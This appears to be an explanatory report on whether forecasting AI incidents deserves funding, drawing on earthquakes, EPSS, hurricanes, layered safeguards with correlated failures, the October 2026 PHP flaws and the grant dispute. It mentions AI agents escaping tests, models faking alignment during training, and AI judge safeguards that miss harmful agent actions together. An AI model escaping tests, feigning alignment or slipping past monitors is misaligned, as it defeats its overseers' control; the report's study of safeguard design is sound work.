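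Supporters of virus discovery replied that a catalogue isn't meant to predict the next pandemic. It would record which animals carry which viruses and where, so health workers would know where to look and vaccine researchers could work on whole families of viruses. Shaman (2018), in *Pandemic preparedness and forecast*, takes a middle position, valuing maps of where diseases are likely to emerge but also calling for more surveillance and real-time forecasts of how outbreaks spread. Forecasting an outbreak that has already begun is much more promising, because new cases arrive every day and show within weeks whether a forecast was right.

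COVID-19 arrived just as PREDICT was ending, and the programme had given no warning of it. However, a laboratory in Bangkok that had worked with PREDICT identified the first confirmed case outside China. As at Parkfield, much of the lasting benefit came from trained people and working equipment, which a funder could have paid for without trying to predict anything. Earlier research on SARS and MERS, two related diseases that had already caused outbreaks in people, also helped vaccine developers move quickly.

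USAID started a $125 million successor to PREDICT in 2021 and ended it two years later, after critics warned that collecting unknown viruses could itself cause an outbreak. A forecaster who describes in detail how AI could help an attacker runs a similar risk. *A new twenty-first century science for effective epidemic response* (Bedford, Farrar and colleagues, 2019) suggests a better model for spending: a continuous cycle of preparation, response and recovery instead of a series of separate crises.

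### Software flaws

Most companies' computers have far more known flaws than their staff can fix. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, which Jacobs and Roytman presented at a security conference in 2019, describes a way to decide which to fix first. For every published flaw, EPSS estimates the probability that someone will use it in an attack within the next 30 days. It therefore produces a huge number of forecasts of specific events.

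Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* explains the two usual measures of how well this works. Coverage is the share of attacked flaws that a team fixes, which is the hit rate under another name. Efficiency is the share of the team's fixes that went to flaws someone attacked. Tenable, a company that sells security software, gives approximate figures from a July 2024 study. The last column of this table applies them to an imaginary set of 1,000 flaws that attackers will use:

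| Fix every flaw with a probability of at least | Coverage | Efficiency | Fixes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 80% | 750 |
| 10% | 80% | 50% | 1,600 |

The lower threshold requires 850 more fixes to catch another 200 attacked flaws, or just over four fixes for each. That is worthwhile if leaving an attacked flaw open costs the company more than about four times as much as fixing a flaw.

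The forecasts are also much better than many companies' simple rule of fixing every flaw with a severity rating of at least seven out of ten. In earlier data from FIRST, the association of security teams that publishes EPSS, following this rule would have fixed about 82% of the attacked flaws, but only about 4% of the fixes would have been for flaws that anyone attacked. For the imaginary 1,000 flaws, the rule would take roughly 20,000 fixes to do about as well as EPSS does with 1,600.

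The developers of EPSS can check their forecasts far more often than the Parkfield scientists could. They see evidence of attacks on around 12,000 different flaws every month, so they soon find out when the model is wrong. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) describes the fourth version of the model, produced after just over six years of work. That is about a quarter of the average time between earthquakes at Parkfield.

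The system covers only flaws that someone has published, so it couldn't have flagged the unknown flaw that let OpenAI's agents escape their test. It also predicts whether anyone will attack a flaw anywhere, not whether a particular hospital is in danger. A hospital should probably fix a flaw in its ventilators even if the probability of an attack is low. CERT/CC, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, examined when an earlier version of the system was appropriate, and has developed its own method, which takes more account of who is making the decision.

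AI may make EPSS less accurate for a while, since models can now write working attacks for flaws that human hackers wouldn't have bothered to exploit. But any such change should show up quickly in the monthly data.

### Weather

Some weather forecasts were once no better than earthquake predictions. During the Second World War, the economist Kenneth Arrow worked with military forecasters who had to predict the weather a month ahead. In Arrow's account, quoted by Stein and colleagues, the statisticians found the forecasts no better than chance, and the forecasters asked to stop making them. They were told that the general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them "for planning purposes". AI funders who need a number for their plans may also be tempted to use forecasts they know are unreliable.

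Forecasts a few days ahead have since become very good. By the late 2010s, three-day forecasts of a hurricane's path were more accurate than one-day forecasts had been 40 years earlier. Meteorologists understand the physics, watch storms develop by satellite, and find out every day how accurate their forecasts were.

Accurate forecasts don't save people who have nowhere safe to go. In 1970 a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. Surveys suggested that about 90% of people in the area had known it was coming, but only about 1% took refuge in strong buildings. Bangladesh later built thousands of shelters and trained volunteers to spread warnings and help people reach them. When Cyclone Sidr, another very powerful storm, hit in 2007, it killed about 3,400 people. That fall of roughly 99% is too large to dismiss as luck, but the shelters and warnings don't explain all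 of it, because the two storms struck different places at different tides and the country had also become richer.

Forecasts are much less useful for things that can't move, such as the house a family leaves behind when it evacuates before a hurricane. The National Institute of Building Sciences estimates that hurricane rules in building codes save about $10 for every $1 spent ($5.6 billion for $540 million).

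### Five conditions for useful prediction

*Bad Assumptions or Bad Luck*, a short paper on the Tohoku earthquake, notes that the ability to forecast, predict and warn varies greatly between earthquakes, storms, floods and other disasters. Prediction has worked best where forecasters had many past cases and fast feedback to learn from, the underlying mechanism changed little, and someone was ready to act on a warning and had enough time to do so.

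| | Many past cases | Stable mechanism | Fast feedback | Enough lead time | Action ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, where people have shelter |
| Attacks on published software flaws | Yes | Partly | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| A particular large earthquake | No | Yes, but hidden | No | No | Partly |
| The next pandemic virus | No | Partly | No | Unclear | No |

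How much warning people need depends on what they have to do. Physics Today describes systems that detect an earthquake once it has started and warn people before the shaking reaches them. A few seconds is enough to get under a table or stop dangerous work, but not to evacuate a city. An AI company that can shut down an agent instantly also needs very little warning, provided it notices what the agent is doing.

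AI incidents vary at least as much as natural disasters. The scores below are judgements, and some could reasonably move up or down a step:

| Kind of AI incident | Many past cases | Stable mechanism | Fast feedback | Enough lead time | Action ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams using AI-made text, voices or video | Yes | Partly | Partly | Usually | Yes |
| AI-assisted attacks on published flaws | Yes | Partly | Yes | Usually, but shrinking | Yes |
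| Self-driving car crashes | Yes | Partly | Yes, in California | Partly | Yes |
| AI agents breaking out of tests | A few | No | Yes, for the tester | Partly | Yes |
| AI-assisted epidemic | No | Partly | No | Unclear | Partly |
| AI-assisted national blackout | No | Partly | No | Unclear | Partly |
| Loss of control of a highly capable AI | No | No | No | Unclear | Mostly no |

Scams are well suited to forecasting because criminals reuse the same tricks in one country after another, so a bank can warn its customers about a trick before it reaches them. However, forecasters get slower feedback because many victims never report the crime. Attacks on published software flaws are even better suited, but the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) already forecasts these, whether or not the attacker uses AI. A funder may achieve more by improving EPSS than by paying for a separate forecast about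 AI.

Self-driving cars get a "yes" for feedback only because California requires collision reports. With press reports alone, they would have got a "no". The models used in agent tests change every few months, so past cases quickly go out of date, but the tester can see within hours what happened and can easily block internet access.

Adding up the "yes" scores would be a mistake, because one missing condition can make the others useless, as the lack of shelters did in 1970.

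Some gaps are much easier to fill than others. A government can speed up feedback by requiring companies to report incidents, and a hospital can prepare its response by agreeing on who will disconnect its computers and when. Funding cannot provide a long record of AI-assisted epidemics, because that would require many of them to happen. Laboratory trials can provide evidence only about individual steps toward such an epidemic.

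The worst AI incidents look more like earthquakes than hurricanes, so the practical approach is to do as engineers do with hazard maps and estimate the long-run risk roughly, then build protection that doesn't depend on the date. The Japanese government, for example, gives a 70% chance of a major earthquake directly beneath the Tokyo region within 30 years, or about 4% a year if the risk is constant. The Asia Business Daily's *Has the Countdown to a Major Earthquake Begun?* reports that the government estimates such an earthquake could kill up to about 18,000 people and aims to reduce that number by more than half within ten years.

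## Whether layers hold against failures nobody forecast

Layers of protection against AI incidents can fail together for a single reason, as the breakwater and the evacuation did at Kamaishi. Having several layers then helps much less than one would expect from multiplying their individual failure rates.

### How a shared cause weakens every layer

Suppose a hospital has three layers of protection, and each fails to stop one attack in ten. If the layers fail independently, the chance that an attack gets past all three is

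0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that defeats all three layers at once, such as a blind spot in an AI model on which they all rely. That cause accounts for 1% of attacks (a tenth of 10%). Each layer also fails for reasons of its own in 9% of attacks, so the chance that all three fail is about

0.01 + 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09 ≈ 0.0107, or 1.1%.

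That is about ten times worse, even though each layer still stops nine attacks in ten.

Reliability engineers call the share of failures that have a common cause the beta factor, or β. If each of *n* layers fails with probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail is roughly

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ.

Adding layers shrinks only the second term. If each layer fails 10% of the time, the chance of total failure is:

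| Beta factor | Three layers | Ten layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.00000001% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use the top and bottom figures for ten layers to explain why AI researchers should study which safety techniques fail together. The middle rows matter more to a funder. With three layers and a beta factor of 10%, paying for a fourth layer only lowers the chance of total failure from 1.07% to 1.01%. Halving the beta factor instead lowers it to 0.59%.

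The model is a simplification, since a real cause may defeat two layers and leave the third working. It also doesn't provide the beta factor, and finding it requires testing the layers together.

### What AI safeguards have in common

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, did this for safeguards that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent takes them. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the action's text, and the other four were AI models acting as judges. Yang tested all five on 1,119 actions, including 560 that a safeguard should block.

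| Pair of safeguards | Share each missed | Both would miss if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge failed almost independently, but when one of the two AI judges missed a harmful action, the other also missed it about half the time.

Yang also measured what an extra safeguard would add to a panel of three AI judges, counting a referral to a human as a miss. A fourth judge caught between 0 and 13 of the harmful actions that the panel had missed, depending on which judges were on it, while the rules caught between 17 and 28. Expanding the rules reduced their misses by a fifth when they were tested alone, but the expansion added nothing to any panel, because the judges had already caught the extra actions. A funder who chose safeguards by their individual scores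 would have paid for the expansion and got no extra protection.

It's unclear why the judges failed together. They may share blind spots, or some actions may be hard for anyone to recognise as harmful. Yang estimates that this difficulty explains 32% to 62% of the shared failures, depending on the method. The actions came from fixed lists, so people trying to get round safeguards would probably succeed more often.

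Buying models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random, partly because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. Shared errors may therefore become more common as models improve.

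Compressing models' answers may be a cheap way to choose models that fail differently. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended questions. If two models' answers compress much better together than separately, the models probably write in similar patterns. On a scale where 0 is chance, agreement on wrong answers in separate tests was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Comparing the meaning of the answers instead showed almost no difference. The relationship is modest and would need to be tested on safeguards before anyone relied on it for them.

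AI companies increasingly use AI to write, review and test software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that if one family of models does all three jobs, flaws it can't recognise will pass every stage. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that using several models only partly solves this. In that paper, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus used AI agents to repeat a 1986 study in which 27 people independently wrote the same program. They ran 48 of the agents' programs on a million test cases. At least two programs failed in 429 of those cases, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

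Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the instructions given to every agent. Even so, when the researchers grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million cases. Shared failures are therefore a reason to expect less from an extra layer, but not a reason to stop funding extra layers.

Human reviewers can also fail together with the machines they check. Hoffmann describes a testing company that used voice-recognition software to find people who had sent someone else to take their English test for a UK visa. As a second layer, two members of staff had to agree before the company rejected a result. The software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious, and the staff classified more than half of those as invalid. The UK government cancelled visas and began deportations as a result. Hoffmann thinks the staff probably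 trusted the software too much and judged each recording with its result already in mind. They would have been a more independent layer if they had listened to the recordings before seeing the software's results.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes spreading safeguards across different mechanisms, models and organisations. Yang's results are good evidence for using different mechanisms, while Kim and colleagues' results suggest that using different models alone is not enough. Involving different organisations helps because one overworked team can neglect several layers at once.

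Funders of forecasts also have to deal with correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. A funder who averages three AI forecasts therefore shouldn't treat them as three independent opinions. Some correlation is unavoidable, because if three good forecasters each give an event a 10% chance and it happens, all three will be wrong by 90 points in the same direction.

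### Whether alignment techniques fail together

Alignment techniques are methods of making an AI system behave as its developers intend. Dung and Mai compared seven of them against seven conditions that could make them fail. They found that the techniques that need the fewest resources to use today overlap the most in the conditions that could make them fail.

In the most common of the three techniques, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the answers they prefer. In another, an AI system rates the answers according to written principles. In the third, a weaker system supervises the training of a stronger one. The first could fail if AI systems became too capable for people to judge their answers, and the other two could fail if AI abilities jumped suddenly from one generation to the next. All three assume that judging an answer is easier than producing it, and could fail if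 a model learned early in training to pretend to share its developers' goals. Dung and Mai attribute most of this overlap to the way the three techniques fit into the same standard training process.

Other combinations look more promising, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In debate, two systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, which is meant to expose a system that is only pretending. Representation engineering changes the patterns inside a model that produce its behaviour. It might miss a model that is pretending, but it should still work under most of the conditions that defeat debate. Both could still fail if a model behaves well in training but badly in unfamiliar situations.

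In Dung and Mai's analysis, the only one of the seven techniques that avoids that weakness is "Scientist AI", a proposed kind of system that answers questions without pursuing goals of its own. It would probably be less capable than ordinary models for some time, so companies have little commercial reason to build it. Dung and Mai suggest public funding for such projects.

They call their analysis exploratory, and they base it on arguments rather than tests of the techniques together. It identifies conditions in which several techniques could fail but doesn't estimate how likely those conditions are. It also leaves out monitoring and other measures that limit the harm from a badly aligned system, and those measures may fail more independently.

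Still, their advice to favour techniques that fail differently, even if they fail more often, follows from the arithmetic. Suppose a company's existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. One addition fails only 5% of the time, but always in cases where the existing safeguard fails too. Another fails 30% of the time, independently of the existing safeguard. The chance that both safeguards fail is 5% with the first addition and 3% with the second.

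### How much foresight a layer needs

A layer can also fail because its designers anticipated the wrong dangers. Yang's fixed rules missed 6.1% of harmful actions in one collection, which the developers had already used to find missed cases and write extra rules. They missed 52.9% in another collection, which involved no attacker but covered areas the rules did not target, such as cloud accounts and databases.

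AI judges depend less than rules do on foreseeing specific failures, and they caught some of the actions that the rules missed. But on another outside collection, all the layers missed most of the harmful actions, and the rules and judges no longer failed independently. So layers that fail independently on familiar dangers may not do so on unfamiliar ones, where a funder most needs them to.

Hoffmann's six mechanisms of harm help show how much foresight different layers need. The examples and measures in this table come from her report, and the last column is a judgement based on them.

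| How the harm happens | Example | A measure that helps | What people have to foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Apps that make fake nude images | Ban that use | The harmful use |
| Misuse | Criminals use a chatbot to write malicious software | Safeguards on the model | Broad kinds of misuse |
| Attack on an AI system | Researchers make a car's autopilot steer into oncoming traffic | Don't rely on a single input | That some part may be compromised |
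| AI failure | Software miscalculates disabled people's hours of home care | Let people appeal to a human | That some decisions will be wrong |
| Failure of human oversight | Staff trust faulty voice-recognition software | Check many decisions together | That people may trust the machine too much |
| Integration harm | A gunfire detector sends police on so many calls that they respond more slowly to emergencies | Assess the effects before using the system | What the system will do in that particular place |

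AI failure was the most common mechanism, contributing to 89 of a random sample of 200 incidents. Appeals are a good general protection against it because nobody has to predict the error. In the Arkansas home-care case, the errors affected more than 19% of the people in the programme. Neither the state agency nor the supplier found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. However, an appeal comes after at least some of the harm, and many people can't afford a lawsuit.

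Integration harm is different because the system works as intended. Hoffmann writes that reducing this risk "requires predicting potential impacts" before deployment. In Chicago, the gunfire detector led to about 70 police dispatches a day, and an evaluation found that officers arrived later at other emergencies and made fewer arrests. No safeguard against errors or hackers would have prevented this, because preventing it required someone to ask where the extra officers would come from.

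A funder who refused to pay for any prediction would therefore leave a gap in the layers of defence. But this kind of prediction depends more on knowledge of one workplace or service than on a probability and a date. The dispatchers could probably have provided much of that knowledge.

### Estimating what testing has missed

Developers can estimate how often to expect failures nobody has thought of, even though they can't list them. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 for estimating the chance that the next animal someone sees will belong to a species they haven't seen before.

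The basic estimate is simple:

chance that the next session shows a new kind of failure ≈ kinds of failure seen exactly once ÷ number of sessions.

If testers run 1,000 sessions and see 80 kinds of failure exactly once each, the estimated chance that the next session will show a new kind is 8%. Seeing many kinds only once suggests that many others have not yet appeared.

If a developer checks this estimate after every session and releases the system as soon as it looks low enough, the low estimate may be due to chance. Li and colleagues therefore designed an upper limit that holds at a chosen confidence level no matter how often the developer checks it.

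The method was tested on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, in which an AI judge and a sorting program had found 538 kinds of failure. The chance of seeing a new kind of failure started at around 15% and fell slowly to below 10%. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish with 95% confidence that the chance was below 10%. Using a cheap, imperfect AI checker for most sessions cut the number that needed a fully reliable check to 896, but raised the total number of sessions to 8,943.

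A 10% chance of a new failure in the next session is still high for an agent that can delete files or spend money. A company that gets this result could test for longer, or release the agent with narrow permissions and good backups. The method forecasts how often new failures will occur, not what they will be, and this can help a funder decide how much to spend on general protection.

It can't do the same for catastrophes. If a failure happens once in 10,000 sessions, a test of 3,045 sessions has about a 74% chance of missing it, yet a company running a million sessions a day should expect about 100 such failures daily. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm if an extremely rare failure could do arbitrarily large harm. The guarantee also holds only if real use resembles the test or differs from it in a way the developer knows,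 which is a strong assumption for a product that people keep finding new uses for.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, governments and companies around the world took websites offline because of two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. The flaws could let an attacker take over a website's server without a password. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) explains that they were in the core of PHP itself, so a website could be vulnerable even if its own code was perfect. The flaws were therefore a common cause of vulnerability across a huge number of websites.

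Ordinary maintenance should have dealt with the problem much earlier. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI helped expose critical flaws in the code powering most websites* (2026), PHP's developers had known about the flaws since at least 2024. They couldn't see a practical way to exploit the flaws, and every proposed fix had disadvantages, so the work stalled. The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit behind the language, called the delay a "structural failure" and blamed it on the security team's decisions and lack of resources.

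An expert audit hadn't removed the flaws either. PHP Architect's *PHP Security in 2025* (2025) describes how the security company Quarkslab spent two months on the parts of PHP where an attack could affect the most websites. Quarkslab rated the code's general security as good, according to heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities*. Choosing the most likely targets was a sensible use of two months, but the audit didn't cover the rest of a very large program.

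On 30 July 2026 another security company, Calif, began an audit with OpenAI's models at the foundation's request. Within two weeks it had found a way to exploit one of the flaws. OpenAI and the security company Wiz also found exploitable flaws with AI, and a coalition spent about two months preparing a fix in secret. These are the layers that then protected websites:

| Layer | What it achieved | Cost or weakness |
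|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted search | Found a working attack, apparently before criminals did | Criminals can use AI in the same way |
| Secret repair | Gave developers about two months to write and test a fix | Details leaked, so the fix came out a day early |
| Firewall filters | Blocked known attacks on some sites before the announcement | Gave only partial protection |
| The patch | Closed the two flaws | Didn't cover PHP 8.1 and older, and showed attackers where to look |
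| Switching websites off | Protected sites that couldn't install the patch at once | Interrupted public services |

The internet company Cloudflare turned on its filters about nine hours before the announcement, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. It then saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks in the first 45 minutes, and later millions. DT Next's *What Is PHP?* reports that an Amazon decoy system had recorded an attempt four days before the patch. Somebody outside the coalition had probably learned of the flaw by then.

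Three days after the announcement, the PHP Foundation said it had seen no successful attacks, although Amazon had described the flaw as "broadly exploited". Intruders can stay hidden for months, so the early lack of known break-ins is encouraging but not conclusive.

The shutdowns did a different kind of harm by disrupting public services. The UK took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution. NDTV Profit's *Government Websites Go Offline In Europe After Critical PHP Flaws* lists the Dutch government's main portal and several hospital websites among the other sites that went offline. Websites written in other programming languages stayed up, as did those whose operators could install the fix quickly, according to The Straits Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI uncovers flaws in code* (2026).

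The cost-loss rule shows why quick repairs matter. Suppose a day offline costs a town council $20,000 and a break-in would cost it $1 million. If installing the patch takes a day, the council should switch the website off only if it thinks the chance of a break-in that day is above 2%. If installing it takes an hour, switching off costs about $830, which is worth paying even if the chance of a break-in during that hour is only 0.1%. Money spent in advance on faster patching therefore also makes emergency shutdowns cheaper, whatever the next flaw turns out to be.

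People who favour layers can fairly say that the world got through this without anyone forecasting these two flaws. But the filters and the patch existed only because Calif and the others found the flaws in time. Switching a website off was the only response that didn't require knowing how the attack worked, and the owner still had to know when to do it.

The case also supports some forecasting. When the security team let the repair stall in 2024, it was implicitly forecasting that nobody would find a practical attack. A Wiz researcher told WIRED that the bug went unfixed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". The team could have avoided the mistake without predicting the events of October 2026. It only needed to ask which postponed repairs would become urgent if AI got better at writing attacks, and to ask again whenever a more capable model appeared.

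Leaving the flaws alone would mostly have given criminals a chance to find them first, since downloadable models are only months behind. Tom's Hardware objects that the flaws might have stayed harmless if nobody had used AI to exploit them. That would be a good reason to wait if only defenders had capable models.

There will probably be many more cases like this. OpenAI says it has already found several other significant flaws and expects such findings "to increase sharply in the coming months", according to Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026). OpenAI has proposed a standard process for telling organisations that protect many others about a flaw early, so they can prepare filters and updates. However, each additional organisation told makes a leak more likely.

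The repairs may also be incomplete. Two days after the PHP patch, the project disclosed a related flaw that affected fully updated versions. DT Next's *AI Discovered a Critical Security Flaw Underpinning Websites* notes that small organisations with few security staff are often slow to install patches. Outside money could clearly help them.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that tests of their unreleased models had separately exposed weaknesses in some of the encryption methods that internet users rely on. The problem is in the mathematics behind those methods, so correcting a line of code won't solve it. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

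This time, a replacement already existed. Researchers had long expected quantum computers to break much of today's encryption, and the US standards agency NIST had published "post-quantum" standards designed to resist them. Those standards rely on different mathematics, so the new weaknesses don't affect them. A defence against a predicted threat therefore also helped against one its designers had not been trying to stop.

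The work to replace encryption that future computers could break is one of the best examples of forecasting that was worth funding. A broad expectation about a future capability was enough to justify years of work, without anyone having to predict which computer would break which bank's encryption, or in what year. A funder who insisted on a dated forecast might still not have funded the work.

The case is also good evidence for layers that work in different ways. If engineers had responded to the quantum threat only by strengthening the old mathematics, the new weaknesses might have affected both the old system and its replacement. The designers were partly lucky, since they couldn't have known that the new standards would escape weaknesses nobody had found yet, but choosing different mathematics improved their chances.

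But a published standard protects only the people who use it. OpenAI and Anthropic had expected to take several more years to switch, and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Large organisations have to find every place where they use the old encryption, replace old equipment and coordinate with suppliers and customers. Libnanews' *Encryption* warns that anyone who waits for an immediate threat before looking for those places may not have enough time.

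Lupa.cz's *Našli jsme slabiny v šifrování, které chrání internet* reports that, according to the US National Security Agency, attackers are collecting encrypted data now so that they can read it later. Some damage may therefore already be beyond repair. Suppose a hospital takes five years to change its encryption and needs to keep its records secret for 20 years. If an attacker copied a record on the last day of the old system, it would still need 20 years of protection, so the hospital has to start 25 years before anyone can break the old encryption. This lead time is a strong argument for acting on a rough forecast, because a precise one would almost certainly come too late.

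Post-quantum cryptography may have its own weaknesses. Lupa.cz reports that Anthropic recently found possible problems in some post-quantum methods, which the two companies describe as unrelated to the December discovery. If everyone moves to the same new mathematics, a single flaw in it could again affect most of the internet. Organisations that are replacing their encryption anyway should make it easy to replace again, so that the next change takes weeks rather than years.

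## What the money has bought, and whether forecasting displaces mitigation

Funders have promised much more for protection than for forecasting, which is unsurprising because replacing a hospital's encryption costs far more than asking experts how likely someone is to break it. Philanthropists have spent a total of nearly $100 million on forecasting, by one estimate. In a single announcement in October 2026, Britain promised more than five times as much for defences against biological, cyber and AI threats. Most of the protection money is too new to have produced results, while people have been arguing for years about what the forecasting money achieved.

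### What forecasting has cost

The figure of nearly $100 million comes from the former top forecaster on Manifold who called for an end to forecasting grants in 2026. It covers money from effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their donations and careers. The critic named many recipients but didn't publish a full list, so the total is hard to check.

Grant records confirm about $25.3 million, roughly a quarter of the money. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute* lists a $10.08 million grant to the institute, and Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, which copies the funder's records, lists another $6.3 million over three years. Metaculus received $5.5 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus*, and another $2.75 million, according to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also gave $550,000 to Sage, which makes forecasting tools,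 and another $100,000 went to a test of AI forecasters.

A participant in the dispute said the Forecasting Fund at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave out $15.9 million in 2025, which may include some of the same grants. Together these figures account for $25 million to $41 million. The rest may have gone to other recipients the critic named, such as Manifold and the Good Judgment Project, or the estimate may be too high.

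Much of the money paid for platforms, software and research methods that people can use for any topic, from elections to epidemics. FRI says that most of its funding has gone to AI projects, but these include work on jobs and economic growth as well as on biological attacks. The return on the whole $100 million, good or bad, would therefore be weak evidence of whether forecasts of AI incidents are worth buying.

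Coefficient Giving had planned to spend another $8 million to $10 million on AI tools for forecasting and sound reasoning. In February 2026, it announced in an update to its *Request for Proposals* that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer projects than planned. The fund closed on 30 March, but Coefficient Giving still makes forecasting grants it considers key through other funds, including its AI fund. The critic welcomed the closure but expected these grants to total at least $5 million a year in 2026 and 2027.

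RAND's Forecasting Initiative also ended in 2026. According to RAND, it began at Georgetown University and then moved to the University of Maryland, where it had seed funding from Open Philanthropy. RAND took it over in 2024 and in May 2025 still hoped to make it the world's leading source of crowd forecasts on policy (RAND, 2025). According to its online archive, the initiative collected 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people and scored 298 questions. RAND gives no reason for the closure in its archive notice, so the closure isn't good evidence for either side of the argument.

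### What funders have promised for mitigation

The largest promise is $25 billion from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The foundation is dividing the money between two programmes, AI resilience and medical research, and hasn't said how much each will get. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* nevertheless describes the whole amount as a commitment to "societal resilience in the age of AI". According to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), the foundation set no time frame when it made the promise in October 2025.

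The foundation has little experience of giving away money on this scale. WTOP News reports that OpenAI's nonprofit made only $7.6 million in grants in 2024. In March 2026 the foundation's chair said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, but that sum covers medical research, jobs and community programmes as well as AI resilience.

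The clearest figure for AI resilience comes from Zaremba, the head of that programme, who wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026) dates the announcement to 1 June. The sum is about 0.5% of the $25 billion. Some of it will pay for research on how AI affects young people, which may be valuable but wouldn't stop an attack on a hospital. Some of the foundation's earlier grants were also unrelated to AI resilience. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes a completed $50 million round for community groups and other nonprofits.

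Britain's plans are smaller but much more specific. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* gives a breakdown that adds up to about £620 million. Of this, £415 million (about $555 million) is for security:

- £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million will set up an AI Biosecurity Lab;
- £130 million for cyber defences that protect critical infrastructure and the wider economy;
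- £120 million extra for the AI Security Institute.

The rest is for things like robotics companies, chip design and regional mayors. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* values the lab's backing at up to £300 million. But up to £200 million of that is help from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly credits for using their models, and credits can't pay for protective equipment or a vaccine factory.

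Independent safety research gets far less. The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI companies and several philanthropists set up in 2023, has just over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

| Programme | Amount | What it pays for | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting grants from effective altruists | Nearly $100m (the critic's estimate) | Forecasting | Mostly spent |
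| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | More than $130m | Detection, testing, protection and research | Nearly final in June 2026 |
| UK biosecurity | £165m | Detection and protection | Promised in October 2026 |
| UK cyber defences | £130m | Finding weaknesses and protection | Promised in October 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | £120m extra | Testing and research | Promised in October 2026 |
| AI Safety Fund | More than $10m | Testing and research | Running since 2023 |

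Several of these programmes pay for both knowledge and protection. The AI Biosecurity Lab will work on detecting outbreaks early and developing vaccines and treatments. The other £65 million for biosecurity is also for surveillance and medical countermeasures, according to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The AI Security Institute's tests of new models help people forecast capabilities and show companies which safeguards to fix. Britain's cyber funding pays for AI tools that look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

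CNA's breakdown has no line for dated forecasts of AI incidents. Detecting an outbreak means noticing something that has already started, and testing a model measures what it can do today. Governments clearly pay for information about AI risks, but mostly for information that someone can check within days or weeks.

### The dispute over forecasting grants

The critic mainly complained that supporters of forecasting had started with a tool they liked and then looked for a problem it could solve, as blockchain enthusiasts had. After nearly $100 million in funding, the critic expected to see decisions that forecasts had demonstrably improved, and saw none. Supporters of other effective altruist causes could point to cage-free hens, AI laws that had passed or nearly passed, and about 200,000 lives saved by a malaria charity.

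The critic accepted that the early forecasting grants were worth the risk because the benefits could have been enormous, but argued that a funder who takes such risks also has to stop funding the projects that fail.

The critic also objected that much of the grant money had gone to platforms and tools. If forecasts were useful, the critic argued, donors would mostly be hiring forecasting teams or paying for answers to important questions. The prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket had raised billions of dollars from investors, and many of their markets were about basketball players or the price of bitcoin over the next five minutes.

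The critic thought forecasting had survived because it is fun, has become part of the movement's culture, and lets people feel they are improving the world's knowledge while playing something close to a game. The critic estimated that the movement had spent thousands of person-years on it.

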